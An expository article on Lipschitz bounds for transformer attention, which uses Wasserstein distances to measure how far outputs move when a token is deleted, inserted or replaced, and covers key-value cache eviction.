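# How far a transformer's output can move when a token is deleted or a sentence is negated: what Lipschitz bounds on attention show

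## Texts as distributions of token vectors

A transformer, the type of neural network behind the large language models in general use, represents a text as lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Its sensitivity is how much its output changes when the text changes slightly. In the sentence "The old bridge is safe", deleting "old" changes the meaning little, while adding "not" before "safe" reverses it. Each edit involves only one word, but a user would want a model's answer to change very little after the first and a great deal after the second.

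A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. In *On the Regularity of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) derived such bounds for attention, the operation through which the words of a text affect one another inside a transformer. They named removing a word and negating a sentence as edits their method could handle. Applying such a bound to either edit requires a way to measure the distance between two texts with different numbers of words.

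### Token vectors and the attention formula

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds a column of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model replaces each token in the text with its column, called the token vector. Each layer then turns every token vector into a new one. In a model that generates text, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026, *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*).

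Most steps in a layer act on each token vector separately. Attention is the step that mixes them. It uses three matrices, Q, K and V, whose entries come from training. For a token with vector xᵢ, the product Qxᵢ is its query, Kxᵢ its key and Vxᵢ its value. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of the query of i with the key of j, divided by the square root of k, the number of entries in a query:

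sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √k

A function named softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

The output for token i is the average of all the values, with these weights:

outputᵢ = pᵢ₁Vx₁ + … + pᵢₙVxₙ

For example, suppose a text has three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, and Q, K and V all equal 1, so each token's query, key and value equal its vector.

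| Token vector | Scores with 0, 1, 2 | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 1.85 |

The exponential makes the weights very uneven. For the token at 2, a score of 4 gets more than seven times the weight of a score of 2. Real models do the same computation at a larger scale. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) reports measurements on two older models, BERT and GPT-2, which have token vectors of 768 numbers and twelve attention layers. Each layer runs twelve of these computations in parallel. They are called heads, and each has its own three matrices.

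### From a list of vectors to a distribution

Two inputs of a neural network are usually compared by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. This works for texts only when both have the same number of tokens. In BERT, a text of five tokens is a list of 3,840 numbers and a text of six tokens is a list of 4,608, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Padding the shorter text with blank vectors at the end makes the lengths equal, but a deletion still shifts every later token forward by one place. When "old" is deleted, the comparison matches "old" with "bridge", "bridge" with "is", "is" with "safe" and "safe" with a blank, so it counts one deletion as four changes.

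The attention formula suggests a better way to compare texts, by which token vectors they contain and in what proportions. The formula is a sum over tokens, so the order of the tokens does not affect the result. If the tokens change places, their outputs move with them but are otherwise the same, as long as nothing in the token vectors marks their positions. Meyer and colleagues point out that writing a text twice in a row also leaves the output for each token unchanged. In the toy case, repeating the text to get 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 halves every attention weight and doubles the number of tokens at each value, so the token at 1 still receives 1.58.

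The empirical token distribution of a text X with token vectors x₁, …, xₙ is the probability distribution m(X) that puts mass 1/n on each vector. A vector that occurs twice has mass 2/n. If each word is one token, "The old bridge is safe" has five masses of 1/5. Deleting "old" leaves four masses of 1/4, and adding "not" to the original sentence gives six masses of 1/6.

Nothing is lost in rewriting attention this way. Cole, Nelsen and Furuya (2026), in *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data*, give the formula for any distribution μ of token vectors, with the matrix A standing for QᵀK/√k:

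Att(μ, x) = ∫ exp(x · Ay) Vy dμ(y) / ∫ exp(x · Ay) dμ(y)

When μ is m(X), both integrals are plain averages over the tokens of X, and the ratio equals the ordinary attention output. An attention layer then maps one distribution to another. The layer in the table maps equal masses at 0, 1 and 2 to equal masses at 1.00, 1.58 and 1.85.

Representing a text as m(X) discards its word order and length, which matter to a reader. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same m(X), and so do "no" and "no no". Models in use restore word order by other means, and the theory must be extended to cover them.

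### The Wasserstein distance

We can compare two distributions by the work it takes to turn one into the other. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) describes an operator who ships goods from warehouses to factories and wants the plan with the lowest total cost. For texts, the warehouses are the token vectors of X, each holding 1/n of the goods, and the factories are the token vectors of a second text Y with r tokens, each needing 1/r.

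A shipping plan of this sort is a coupling. It is a table of non-negative numbers πᵢⱼ, where πᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ. Each row must add up to 1/n and each column to 1/r, so that all the stock leaves and every need is met. One token may split its mass among several others, and this is what lets texts of unequal length be compared at all. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the cost of the cheapest coupling, when moving mass costs its amount times the distance it travels:

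W1(m(X), m(Y)) = minimum over all couplings of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|

W2 uses squared distances in the sum and takes the square root of the minimum. Both W1 and W2 are symmetric, are zero only when the two distributions coincide, and satisfy the triangle inequality. The total distance a text moves over a series of edits is therefore at most the sum of the distances it moves at each step.

Suppose X has three token vectors, at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and Y has two, at 0 and 3. Splitting each distribution's mass into six parcels of 1/6 puts X's parcels at 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and Y's at 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3. Matching the parcels in sorted order is always an optimal plan on a line, as Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. The parcels move distances of 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 1, which total 5, so W1 = 5/6, or about 0.83. Half of the mass at 1 moves to 0 and the other half moves to 3. The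 squared distances are 0, 0, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which average 7/6, so W2 is the square root of 7/6, or about 1.08.

W1 has a second definition, known as its dual form, which contains no shipping plan. Take any function f whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Average f over X, average it over Y, and subtract. W1 is the largest difference that any such f can produce:

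W1(m(X), m(Y)) = maximum over all such f of (average of f over X − average of f over Y)

Peyré and Cuturi use prices to explain why the two forms agree. Suppose an outside firm offers to do the shipping, charging a fee for each unit it collects at a warehouse and another for each unit it delivers to a factory, with rates that depend on the location. If the two fees together never exceed the direct cost of any route, the firm's total bill cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest plan, and with the best choice of fees it equals that cost. So every coupling gives an upper bound on W1, every admissible f gives a lower bound, and if the two bounds are equal, their common value is W1. In the example, let f be minus the distance from the point 1. Its average is −2/3 over X and −3/2 over Y. The difference is again 5/6, so no coupling gives a smaller value.

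The dual form suits attention because the numerator and denominator of the attention formula are both averages of functions over the tokens. W1 limits how far such an average can shift when one text replaces another, provided the function being averaged is not too steep.

W2 gives long moves more weight than W1 does because it averages squared distances. For example, points at 1 and 2 can be turned into points at 2 and 3 by shifting both by 1, or by leaving the point at 2 in place and moving the other from 1 to 3. The average distance is 1 either way, so the two plans are equivalent under W1. The average squared distance is 1 for the first plan and 2 for the second, so only the first is optimal under W2. W2 is never smaller than W1, and the gap is widest when a few token vectors move far and the rest stay put, which is roughly what happens in a one-word edit.

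Researchers compared documents this way before transformers existed. The Word Mover's Distance, which Peyré describes, is the Wasserstein distance between the word vectors of two documents, with each vector weighted by how often its word occurs. Replacing a word with a near synonym moves a document only a short distance, while replacing it with an unrelated word moves it farther. But the distance reflects meaning only as well as the word vectors do. In an n-word document, "not" is one more vector with mass 1/n, just like "old", and reversing the meaning of the sentence adds nothing extra to the distance.

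### Lipschitz constants, and what a bound can establish

With a distance on both sides, sensitivity becomes a ratio. For a map F and a set S of inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

distance between F(μ) and F(ν) / distance between μ and ν

over all pairs of different inputs in S (strictly the supremum, the smallest number that no ratio exceeds). The set is part of the definition. The function x² has Lipschitz constant 2 between −1 and 1, constant 20 between −10 and 10, and no finite constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper. For the same reason a bound for attention has to state how large the token vectors may be.

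The choice of distance also matters. Vuckovic and colleagues use W1 and measure the gap between two vectors by summing the absolute differences of their entries, whereas Castin and colleagues use W2 and straight-line distance. For vectors with 768 entries, these two vector distances can differ by a factor of up to 28. A W1 constant is also not automatically a W2 constant. Because W1 never exceeds W2, a W1 bound still holds if the input distance is measured in W2, but the output distance must still be measured in W1. *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (2024) incorrectly concludes from the same inequality that a W1 constant carries over to W2.

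The local Lipschitz constant at an input is the largest ratio of output change to input change for very small changes around that input. It equals the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, at that input. This norm is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For inputs of fixed length in a ball, the largest local constant equals the Lipschitz constant on the ball.

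Softmax makes a good worked case. According to *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026), the weights never move more than half as far as the scores do, in straight-line distance. With just two scores, the local constant works out as 2p(1 − p), where p is one of the two weights. When the scores are equal, p is 1/2 and the local constant is 1/2, so the ceiling is reached. When the scores are 5 apart, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007 and the local constant is 0.013, almost forty times below the ceiling. (The constant of attention as a whole takes more work, since the token vectors enter both the scores and the values.)

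If the Lipschitz bound L is 50 and two texts lie 0.01 apart, the outputs lie at most 0.5 apart, but they may be only 0.001 apart or identical. A large bound is therefore compatible with a small change, and large bounds are common in neural networks. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, call even bounding a network's constant from above a hard problem. The standard shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers, and Castin and colleagues note that theoretical bounds for ordinary feed-forward networks appear to be much larger than the true constants. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, each has constant 2, so multiplying gives a bound of 4. Together, though, the two layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With six such pairs in a row, the true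 constant is still 1, but the product is 4,096.

Even a small bound on how far the output can move does not guarantee that the model will pick the same answer. If two candidate answers have probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, a very slight movement can swap their order. Smoothness can explain why a model gives the same answer with and without "not" only if the bound is smaller than the movement needed to change the answer. Showing that an output can move far requires a pair of texts for which it does, rather than an upper bound.

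## The 2021 bound for texts of different lengths

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if token vectors can be arbitrarily large. A finite bound therefore requires limiting the size of the token vectors or changing how attention computes its scores. Vuckovic and colleagues proved a separate theorem for each approach.

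### Why ordinary attention needs bounded inputs

The one-dimensional case is enough to see the problem. If Q, K and V all equal 1, the score between tokens i and j is the product xᵢxⱼ. Moving xᵢ changes the output for token i in two ways, because xᵢ is one of the values in the average and also sets the attention weights. At xᵢ = 0 the rate of change is

rate of change of outputᵢ = variance of the tokens + 1/n

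The 1/n term comes from the token's own place in the average, and the variance comes from changes in the weights. When xᵢ = 0, all the scores are 0, so every token gets weight 1/n. As xᵢ rises above 0, weight shifts from the negative tokens to the positive ones, and the average moves further if these are further apart.

This rate is one entry of the Jacobian, and the variance has no upper limit, so the norm of the Jacobian is also unbounded. With tokens at −10, 0 and 10, the rate is 67, and moving the middle token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.76. With tokens at −100, 0 and 100, the rate is 6,667. Kim and colleagues prove the same result for longer token vectors and several heads, and show that the norm remains unbounded when constant terms are added to the queries and keys.

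Their replacement computes scores from squared distances:

pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−|Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ|² / √k)

They also require Q and K to be the same matrix, because the constant can otherwise be infinite. With Q = K, a token's query equals its key, so a large share of the token's attention goes to itself unless other tokens are close by or very numerous. In the example with tokens at −10, 0 and 10, moving the middle token by 0.1 now moves its output by almost exactly 0.1.

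For this kind of attention, Kim and colleagues prove a bound that holds for token vectors of any size but grows with the number of tokens, n. This growth is roughly logarithmic when distance is measured by the largest change in any single entry. In one dimension, with all matrices equal to 1, their formula gives 11.5 for 100 tokens and 18.7 for 1,000. With Euclidean distance, the bound has a further factor of √n.

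Replacing dot products with squared distances did little harm to performance in the paper's experiments on predicting text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the best test loss was 1.017 for dot products and 1.008 for squared distances (lower is better). Models using dot products failed to train beyond ten layers, while those using squared distances trained with up to eighteen.

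One can also keep the dot products and restrict the token vectors to a closed, bounded set, because any continuously differentiable function has a finite Lipschitz constant on such a set. Kim and colleagues mention this option but warn that knowing the constant is finite is of little use if it could be enormous. Vuckovic and colleagues' main theorem uses this restriction and gives a formula for the constant.

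### Attention in three steps

In *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020) split attention into three operations on distributions, and their 2021 paper keeps the split. It uses a function they call the interaction potential, G(x, y), which is the exponential of the score between x and y. In a transformer, G(x, y) = exp((Qx) · (Ky) / √k).

Attention computes the output for a token vector x in a text X in three steps, starting from the empirical token distribution m(X). The reweighting step multiplies the mass at each token vector y by G(x, y), then rescales the masses so they add up to 1. The lookup step moves the mass at y to the value ℓ(y), which is Vy in a transformer. The averaging step replaces the resulting distribution with a single point at its mean.

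In the earlier example with tokens at 0, 1 and 2, reweighting for the token at 1 changes the masses from 1/3 each to 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Lookup changes nothing because V = 1, and averaging gives an output of 1.58, as in the table for that example. Repeating these steps for every token and giving each output mass 1/n produces the output distribution F(m(X)), where F is the attention layer as a map on distributions.

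### Theorem 14

Let E be a closed, bounded and convex set that contains all the token vectors of both texts. Theorem 14 of the 2021 paper is the inequality

W1(F(m(X)), F(m(Y))) ≤ C · W1(m(X), m(Y))

C = d · Lip(ℓ) · 2 (Lip₁(G) + Lip₂(G)) · diam(E) / ε(G)

The last column of the table gives each factor for a small example. The token vectors are numbers between −1 and 1, and Q, K and V equal 1, so G(x, y) = exp(xy).

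| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Number of entries in a token vector | 1 |
| Lip(ℓ) | Lipschitz constant of the lookup | 1 |
| Lip₁(G) | Greatest steepness of G(x, y) as x moves | e |
| Lip₂(G) | Greatest steepness of G(x, y) as y moves | e |
| diam(E) | Largest distance between two points of E | 2 |
| ε(G) | Smallest value of G on E | 1/e |

In the example, C = 8e², or about 59.1. C does not depend on the number of tokens, which makes this a mean-field bound. The same constant holds for texts of five tokens and five thousand, and X and Y can have different lengths.

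Replacing X by Y changes both the tokens that receive outputs and the context they attend to. In the proof, Vuckovic and colleagues change one at a time and use the triangle inequality to bound the total movement by the sum of the two movements. This is why C contains the sum of Lip₁(G) and Lip₂(G). They then find a factor for each of the three steps.

The factor for averaging is d. Each entry of the mean is the average of a function with Lipschitz constant 1, so by the dual form of W1 the entry moves by at most W1. Adding up the movements of all d entries gives a bound of d · W1.

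The factor for lookup is Lip(ℓ), because for any function f admissible in the dual form, the composition f ∘ ℓ has Lipschitz constant at most Lip(ℓ).

Reweighting is harder because it involves a ratio. The reweighted average of f is the average of G · f divided by the average of G. If x moves to x′ while the context stays the same, G changes by at most Lip₁(G) times the distance from x to x′. We can assume the size of f is at most diam(E), because subtracting a constant from f shifts both reweighted averages equally and doesn't change their difference. The denominator is at least ε(G). Changes in the numerator and the denominator each contribute Lip₁(G) · diam(E) / ε(G), which gives the factor of 2.

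### One query, two contexts

Proposition 18 covers the case in which only the context changes. A single query vector q attends first to X and then to Y:

|Att(m(X), q) − Att(m(Y), q)| ≤ d · Lip(ℓ) · 2 Lip₂(G) · diam(E) / ε(G) · W1(m(X), m(Y))

Here Lip₂(G) needs to cover only this particular q. In the 2021 paper, the result is meant for models such as translators, in which a query from the sentence being written attends to the source text. The 2020 version uses the same inequality to limit the error when a model attends to the wrong set of neighbours, for instance in a graph. This single-query form also suits questions about a model's answer, which usually depends on the output at one position.

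Vuckovic and colleagues prove it by repeating the reweighting argument with Lip₂(G) in place of Lip₁(G), but this step contains an error. If Q = 0, all scores are 0, G equals 1 everywhere, and attention outputs the plain average of the values. Then Lip₂(G) = 0, so the formula implies that the output cannot move. But if X is a single token at 0 and Y is a single token at 1, with V = 1, the output moves from 0 to 1. Theorem 14 fails on the same pair, since Lip₁(G) is also 0. The 2020 version has the same error.

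When the context changes, the average of G · f changes because both G and f take different values on the new tokens. The published proof includes only the change in G. For attention, this means it includes the change in the weights but omits the change in the values they multiply.

A short argument supplies the missing term. Let c be the reweighted average of f over Y, and let g = f − c. The average of G · g over Y is then 0, so the two reweighted averages of f differ by

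(average of G · g over X − average of G · g over Y) / (average of G over X)

The function G · g has a Lipschitz constant of at most max(G) + diam(E) · Lip₂(G), and the denominator is at least ε(G). By the dual form, the correct factor for a change of context is

(max(G) + diam(E) · Lip₂(G)) / ε(G)

This replaces 2 Lip₂(G) · diam(E) / ε(G) in Proposition 18 and in the matching part of Theorem 14. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) includes such a term in its bound for the same situation. One part of its constant contains the factor 1 + R²D²/√d, where R bounds the token vectors, D bounds the parameters, and the 1 accounts for the movement of the values. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) also uses the dual form of W1 to prove that attention is Lipschitz in the query and the context together. The main conclusion of the 2021 paper, that attention on a bounded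 set is Lipschitz in W1, is therefore correct, but the paper's formula for the constant needs the extra term.

The published factor is still large enough whenever diam(E) · Lip₂(G) is at least max(G). It is too small when the scores are nearly constant. In the example, replacing exp(xy) with exp(0.1xy) gives a published constant of 0.49 for Proposition 18, but with one-token texts the output moves exactly as far as the token, which requires a constant of at least 1.

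### Testing the constants

The factor d for averaging is unnecessary. For any coupling π of the two distributions, the difference between their means is the sum of πᵢⱼ(xᵢ − yⱼ), so

|mean of X − mean of Y| = |Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ (xᵢ − yⱼ)| ≤ Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|

and for the cheapest coupling the right-hand side is W1. The correct factor is 1. For BERT's token vectors, with 768 entries, this alone makes the bound 768 times smaller. Vuckovic and colleagues lose the factor by bounding each entry of the mean separately, as if every entry could move by the full W1 at once.

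In the one-dimensional example d is already 1, so the other factors can be tested on their own. For a query and tokens in [−1, 1], the constant in Proposition 18 is

2 · e · 2 / (1/e) = 4e² ≈ 29.6

The corrected factor is (e + 2e) / (1/e) = 3e², about 22.2, so 4e² is a valid bound here despite the error in the proof.

Suppose text X has tokens at −1, 0 and 1, text Y has tokens at −0.5 and 0.5, and the query is q = 1. Splitting each text into six equal parcels and matching them in order moves every parcel by 0.5, so W1 = 0.5. The output is 0.575 for X and 0.231 for Y, a change of 0.344. The bound allows a change of 4e² × 0.5 ≈ 14.8. It is uninformative here because every output is an average of numbers between −1 and 1, so no two outputs can differ by more than 2.

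The bound is informative only when W1 is below 2/29.6, or about 0.07. Replacing one token in a text of n tokens moves the distribution by at most 2/n, so for such an edit the bound is informative only if the text has at least 30 tokens.

Even so, 3e² cannot be improved for this set of inputs. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, with 999 at −1 and one at 1, and the query is again q = 1. The token at 1 gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the attention weight of any other. Moving it from 1 to 0.9 changes the distribution by 0.0001 in W1 and the output by 0.00205, a ratio of 20.5. The ratio approaches 3e² for longer texts and smaller moves. The change in the output is tiny in absolute terms because one token in a thousand has little mass.

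The part of Theorem 14 that covers a moving query is much looser. In the example it also contributes 4e². The output actually changes with the query at a rate equal to the variance of the context tokens under the attention weights, which also appears in Kim and colleagues' counterexample. This variance is at most 1 for numbers between −1 and 1. Adding 1 to the 3e² for a change of context gives a constant of 23.2 for the whole layer, compared with 59.1 from Theorem 14.

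All these constants depend heavily on the size of E. If the query and the tokens range over [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1], ε(G) falls from e⁻¹ to e⁻⁴, the largest value of G rises from e to e⁴, and the constant in Proposition 18 rises from 29.6 to about 47,700. Together, this exponential upper bound and Kim and colleagues' quadratic lower bound give an estimate that Castin and colleagues call very loose. Later work has tightened it.

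### Squared distances and unbounded inputs

Theorem 16 drops the limit on the size of token vectors. Like Kim and colleagues, Vuckovic and colleagues base the scores on squared distance, here in the simple form G(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²) with straight-line distance. For texts of n and r tokens the stated bound is

W1(F(m(X)), F(m(Y))) ≤ 2d · Lip(ℓ) · B · W1(m(X), m(Y))

B = 3 + √d + √d · Lip(G) · √(ln min(n, r) + 1/(2e))

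In one dimension, Lip(G) is about 0.86. When ℓ is the identity, the constant is 10.7 if the shorter text has ten tokens, 12.6 if it has a thousand, and 14.4 if it has a million.

The square root of the logarithm replaces diam(E). Many distant tokens together can still matter, even though each gets hardly any weight. If n tokens lie at distance √(ln n) from the query, each has G = 1/n, and together they weigh as much as one token at the query. Tokens much further away have negligible total weight, so the distance that matters grows only as √(ln n).

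The published proof has a gap, however. It first bounds the change for a single query, replacing averages over tokens with sums to simplify the ratio. This leaves the ratio unchanged, but the difference between two sums is n times the difference between the averages, and the proof then uses W1 as if it bounded the difference between the sums.

For example, let X have one token at 0 and 999 at 4, and let Y be the same text with one token moved from 4 to 1. The output for the query 0 moves by 0.27, but the proof's intermediate bound allows at most 0.019. The query attends almost entirely to the token at 0 in X, while in Y it also gives a large weight to the token at 1.

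The example shows that the proof does not establish Theorem 16 and that the intermediate bound cannot be used for one query's output. It does not refute the theorem itself, which concerns the distribution of all 1,000 outputs, because a shift of 0.27 in one of them contributes only 0.00027 to W1.

### Edits that change the number of tokens

After Theorem 16, Vuckovic and colleagues describe removing words and negating sentences as "out of immediate reach for Jacobian-based techniques". The same reasoning applies to Theorem 14 and Proposition 18.

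A Jacobian covers only small changes. To bound the effect of a larger change, we move the input along a straight line from the old text to the new one and add up the small responses. This works for a replacement. The vector for "safe" can move gradually to the vector for "sound" while the other tokens stay fixed, even though the points in between correspond to no word. It doesn't work for a deletion, because no straight line connects a list of five vectors to a list of four.

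Theorem 14 needs only the W1 distance between the two texts, which it multiplies by a constant, so it covers deletions and insertions directly.

Jacobian bounds can cover these edits indirectly. Repeating a text leaves the outputs of unmasked attention unchanged, so one can repeat a five-token text four times and a four-token text five times, then compare two lists of twenty vectors using the bound for twenty tokens. But the bounds of Kim and colleagues grow with length, and texts of 1,000 and 999 tokens have to be repeated to a common length of 999,000. A mean-field bound avoids this growth because its constant is the same at every length.

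### What the theorem covers

Theorem 14 applies to one layer of attention in which every token attends to every other. Vuckovic and colleagues also describe how to represent several heads and the feed-forward network, which processes each token vector after attention, as operations on distributions. They leave out residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output; layer normalisation, which rescales each token vector; and masked attention, the kind used in models that generate text.

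A residual connection, which adds the input back to the output, raises the constant by at most 1, so in the one-dimensional example the improved constant of 23.2 becomes 24.2.

Layer normalisation helps justify the assumption that E is bounded. Castin and colleagues note that transformers normalise the token vectors before they enter attention, either at the start of a layer or at the end of the previous one. The vectors then lie in a ball whose radius depends only on the parameters of the normalisation. *Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) proves that layer normalisation is Lipschitz when its formula includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero. Accounting for layer normalisation therefore multiplies the bound by another finite factor.

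Cole and colleagues prove Lipschitz estimates for multi-head attention that do not require token vectors to lie in a bounded set. Very large vectors must still be rare enough that the distribution is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

In the one-dimensional example, the outputs stay between −1 and 1, so the same constant, 59.1 from Theorem 14, holds at every layer of a stack. Multiplying the constants gives a bound of about 3,500 for two layers and about 2 × 10²¹ for twelve layers, as in GPT-2, although no output can move by more than 2.

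## Deleting one token

When an edit deletes one token, the distance between the two texts and the change in the attention output for a given query both have exact formulas. We can therefore compare the 2021 bound with the actual change in output.

### The distance between the two texts

Let X be a text with n token vectors, and let Y be the same text without token k. Each remaining token has mass 1/n in X and 1/(n − 1) in Y, a difference of 1/(n(n − 1)). Dividing the deleted token's mass of 1/n equally among the n − 1 remaining tokens makes up exactly this difference. The mass moved times the distance it moves, summed over the remaining tokens, is D/n, where D is the average distance from xₖ to those tokens.

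No plan is cheaper. In the dual form of W1, let f(y) be minus the distance from y to xₖ. The average of f is −D over Y and −D(n − 1)/n over X, since the deleted token contributes 0. The difference is D/n again, so

W1(m(X), m(Y)) = D/n

Deleting "old" from "The old bridge is safe" moves the text by one fifth of the average distance between "old" and the other four words. Inserting a token into a text of n tokens is the same operation in reverse, except that the longer text has n + 1 tokens.

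When one token is substituted, the direct transport plan moves a mass of 1/n from the old vector to the new one. The dual form shows that this plan is optimal for W1. If f is minus the distance to the old vector, the unchanged tokens cancel, leaving the distance between the old and new vectors, divided by n. Vuckovic and colleagues give a general formula for texts of equal length, in which the optimal plan pairs the tokens one to one.

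| Edit to a text of n tokens | W1 | Upper bound on the square of W2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete x | Average distance from x to the remaining tokens, divided by n | Average squared distance from x to the remaining tokens, divided by n |
| Insert y | Average distance from y to the existing tokens, divided by n + 1 | Average squared distance from y to the existing tokens, divided by n + 1 |
| Replace x with y | Distance from x to y, divided by n | Squared distance from x to y, divided by n |

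The last column uses the same shipping plans with squared distances. Its values are only upper bounds, because a chain of short moves can give a smaller total squared distance than one long move. Suppose we delete 2 from the tokens 0, 1 and 2. The plan above sends half of the deleted token's mass to 1 and half to 0, which gives a total squared distance, weighted by mass, of 5/6. A better plan sends all of it to 1 and moves a mass of 1/6 from 1 to 0, which reduces the total to 1/2. W2 is therefore about 0.71, compared with the first plan's upper bound of 0.91. Both plans give a W1 of 0.5.

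W2 can also shrink much more slowly than W1 as the text gets longer. Suppose n − 1 tokens lie at 0 and one lies at 1. If the token at 1 is deleted, every transport plan must move a mass of 1/n a distance of 1, so W1 = 1/n and W2 = 1/√n. These are 0.01 and 0.1 for 100 tokens, and 0.0001 and 0.01 for 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, a W2 bound may therefore allow a one-token edit to change the output a hundred times as much as a W1 bound with the same constant would, even if that constant does not depend on length.

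### The change in the output

For one query, held fixed, let aₖ be the attention weight of the deleted token, vₖ its value, and o and o′ the outputs before and after the deletion.

The deletion leaves the scores of the other tokens as they were. Softmax divides the same exponentials by a smaller total, so each remaining weight aᵢ becomes aᵢ/(1 − aₖ). The old output is therefore a mixture of the deleted value and the new output:

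o = aₖvₖ + (1 − aₖ)o′

Rearranging gives the exact change:

o′ − o = aₖ(o′ − vₖ)

Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, prove an equivalent formula that needs only quantities known before the deletion: the change is aₖ/(1 − aₖ) times the difference o − vₖ. For an insertion, let b be the weight that the new token receives. The new output is b times the new value plus 1 − b times the old output, so

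change = b(new value − old output)

Deleting a token has a large effect only if the token had a substantial weight and its value differs from the weighted average of the other tokens' values. A token with 90 per cent of the attention can be deleted without any effect if its value equals that average. If its value is zero instead, deleting it multiplies the output by ten, because the other tokens' weights all grow tenfold.

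Dividing the size of this change by W1 gives the ratio that a Lipschitz constant has to cover:

|o′ − o| / W1 = naₖ · |o′ − vₖ| / D

The factor naₖ is the token's attention weight relative to the average weight, 1/n. The other factor is the distance from the deleted token's value to the new output, relative to the distance from the deleted token to the other tokens.

### Four tokens and two queries

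Suppose a text has the one-dimensional tokens 1, 1, 1 and −1, with Q, K and V all equal to 1, and we delete −1. The deleted token is 2 away from each of the others, so W1 = 2/4 = 0.5. With the constant 4e² from Proposition 18, the bound on the output change is about 14.8, although the output cannot move by more than 2.

| Query | Weight of the deleted token | Output before | Output after | Change | Change divided by W1 |
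|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.914 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.711 | −0.42 | 1 | 1.42 | 2.84 |

The edit, the input distance and the bound are the same in both rows, yet one output moves more than sixteen times as far as the other. The difference comes entirely from the attention weight of the deleted token. W1 depends only on the token vectors, not on the query, so a bound that uses W1 and one constant for all queries must hold even for the query whose output moves the most.

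In this setting, the bound is more useful for longer inputs. If an input has 999 tokens at −1 and one at 1, deleting the one at 1 gives a W1 of 0.002, and the bound allows the output to change by 0.059. The output moves by 0.015 with query 1, about a quarter of the bound, and by 0.00027 with query −1, less than a two-hundredth of it.

### Deletion from a model's cache

The formula for a fixed query applies to deleting tokens from a key-value cache. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in this cache to avoid recomputing them as it generates text. The cache grows with the text, and developers delete tokens from it to save memory. Deletion leaves the remaining keys and values unchanged, so the formula is exact for a given query and head.

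Many deletion methods rank tokens by attention weight alone. Goel and colleagues added the value term to several of these methods and tested them on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. On LongBench, a collection of long-input tasks, the added term raised the scores of H2O, which ranks tokens by accumulated attention, by more than 30 per cent.

Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026) prove in *DropKV* that the same formula holds when any set of tokens is deleted. The change equals the set's total weight times the difference between the new output and the set's weighted average value, so a small total weight doesn't guarantee a small change. *MomentKV* (2026) reports an average error of over 20 per cent of the output's size on LLaMA-3-8B when H2O chooses the tokens, even though H2O is designed to delete tokens that receive little attention. The average values of the kept and deleted tokens pointed in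 nearly perpendicular directions.

The effects of separate deletions could in principle cancel. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in three models with inputs of 128,000 tokens. They tested whether deleting any one of the tokens with low attention weights would move the output at least partly in a common direction. This was true in about 91 per cent of the cases tested in a Llama and a Mistral model and 77 per cent in a Qwen model. The alignment was usually weak, but enough to rule out complete cancellation.

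A model can still work after losing most of its cache if the tokens to delete are chosen well. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) scores each stored token by how much deleting it would change the attention output, and gives more memory to the heads that concentrate on particular tokens. Limited to one tenth of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 95.7 per cent of its full accuracy on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts. On LongBench it kept 95.9 per cent with 1.5 per cent of the cache.

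### Deleting single words from the text

Deleting a token from the prompt changes more of the computation than deleting it from the cache. The model recomputes the vectors of later tokens at every layer, so their queries change too, and each later token shifts one position earlier. The exact formula therefore describes only part of the change.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, measured the total effect of a deletion in four open models, two from the Qwen-3.5 family and two from Gemma-3. The models wrote out their reasoning on questions about arithmetic, general knowledge and common misconceptions. For each word of the reasoning, the researchers deleted one earlier word at a time and recomputed the next-token probabilities. In their plotted examples, most deletions changed the probabilities little, but deleting a few words,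 some of them far back, changed them a lot, so the effect did not fade smoothly with distance.

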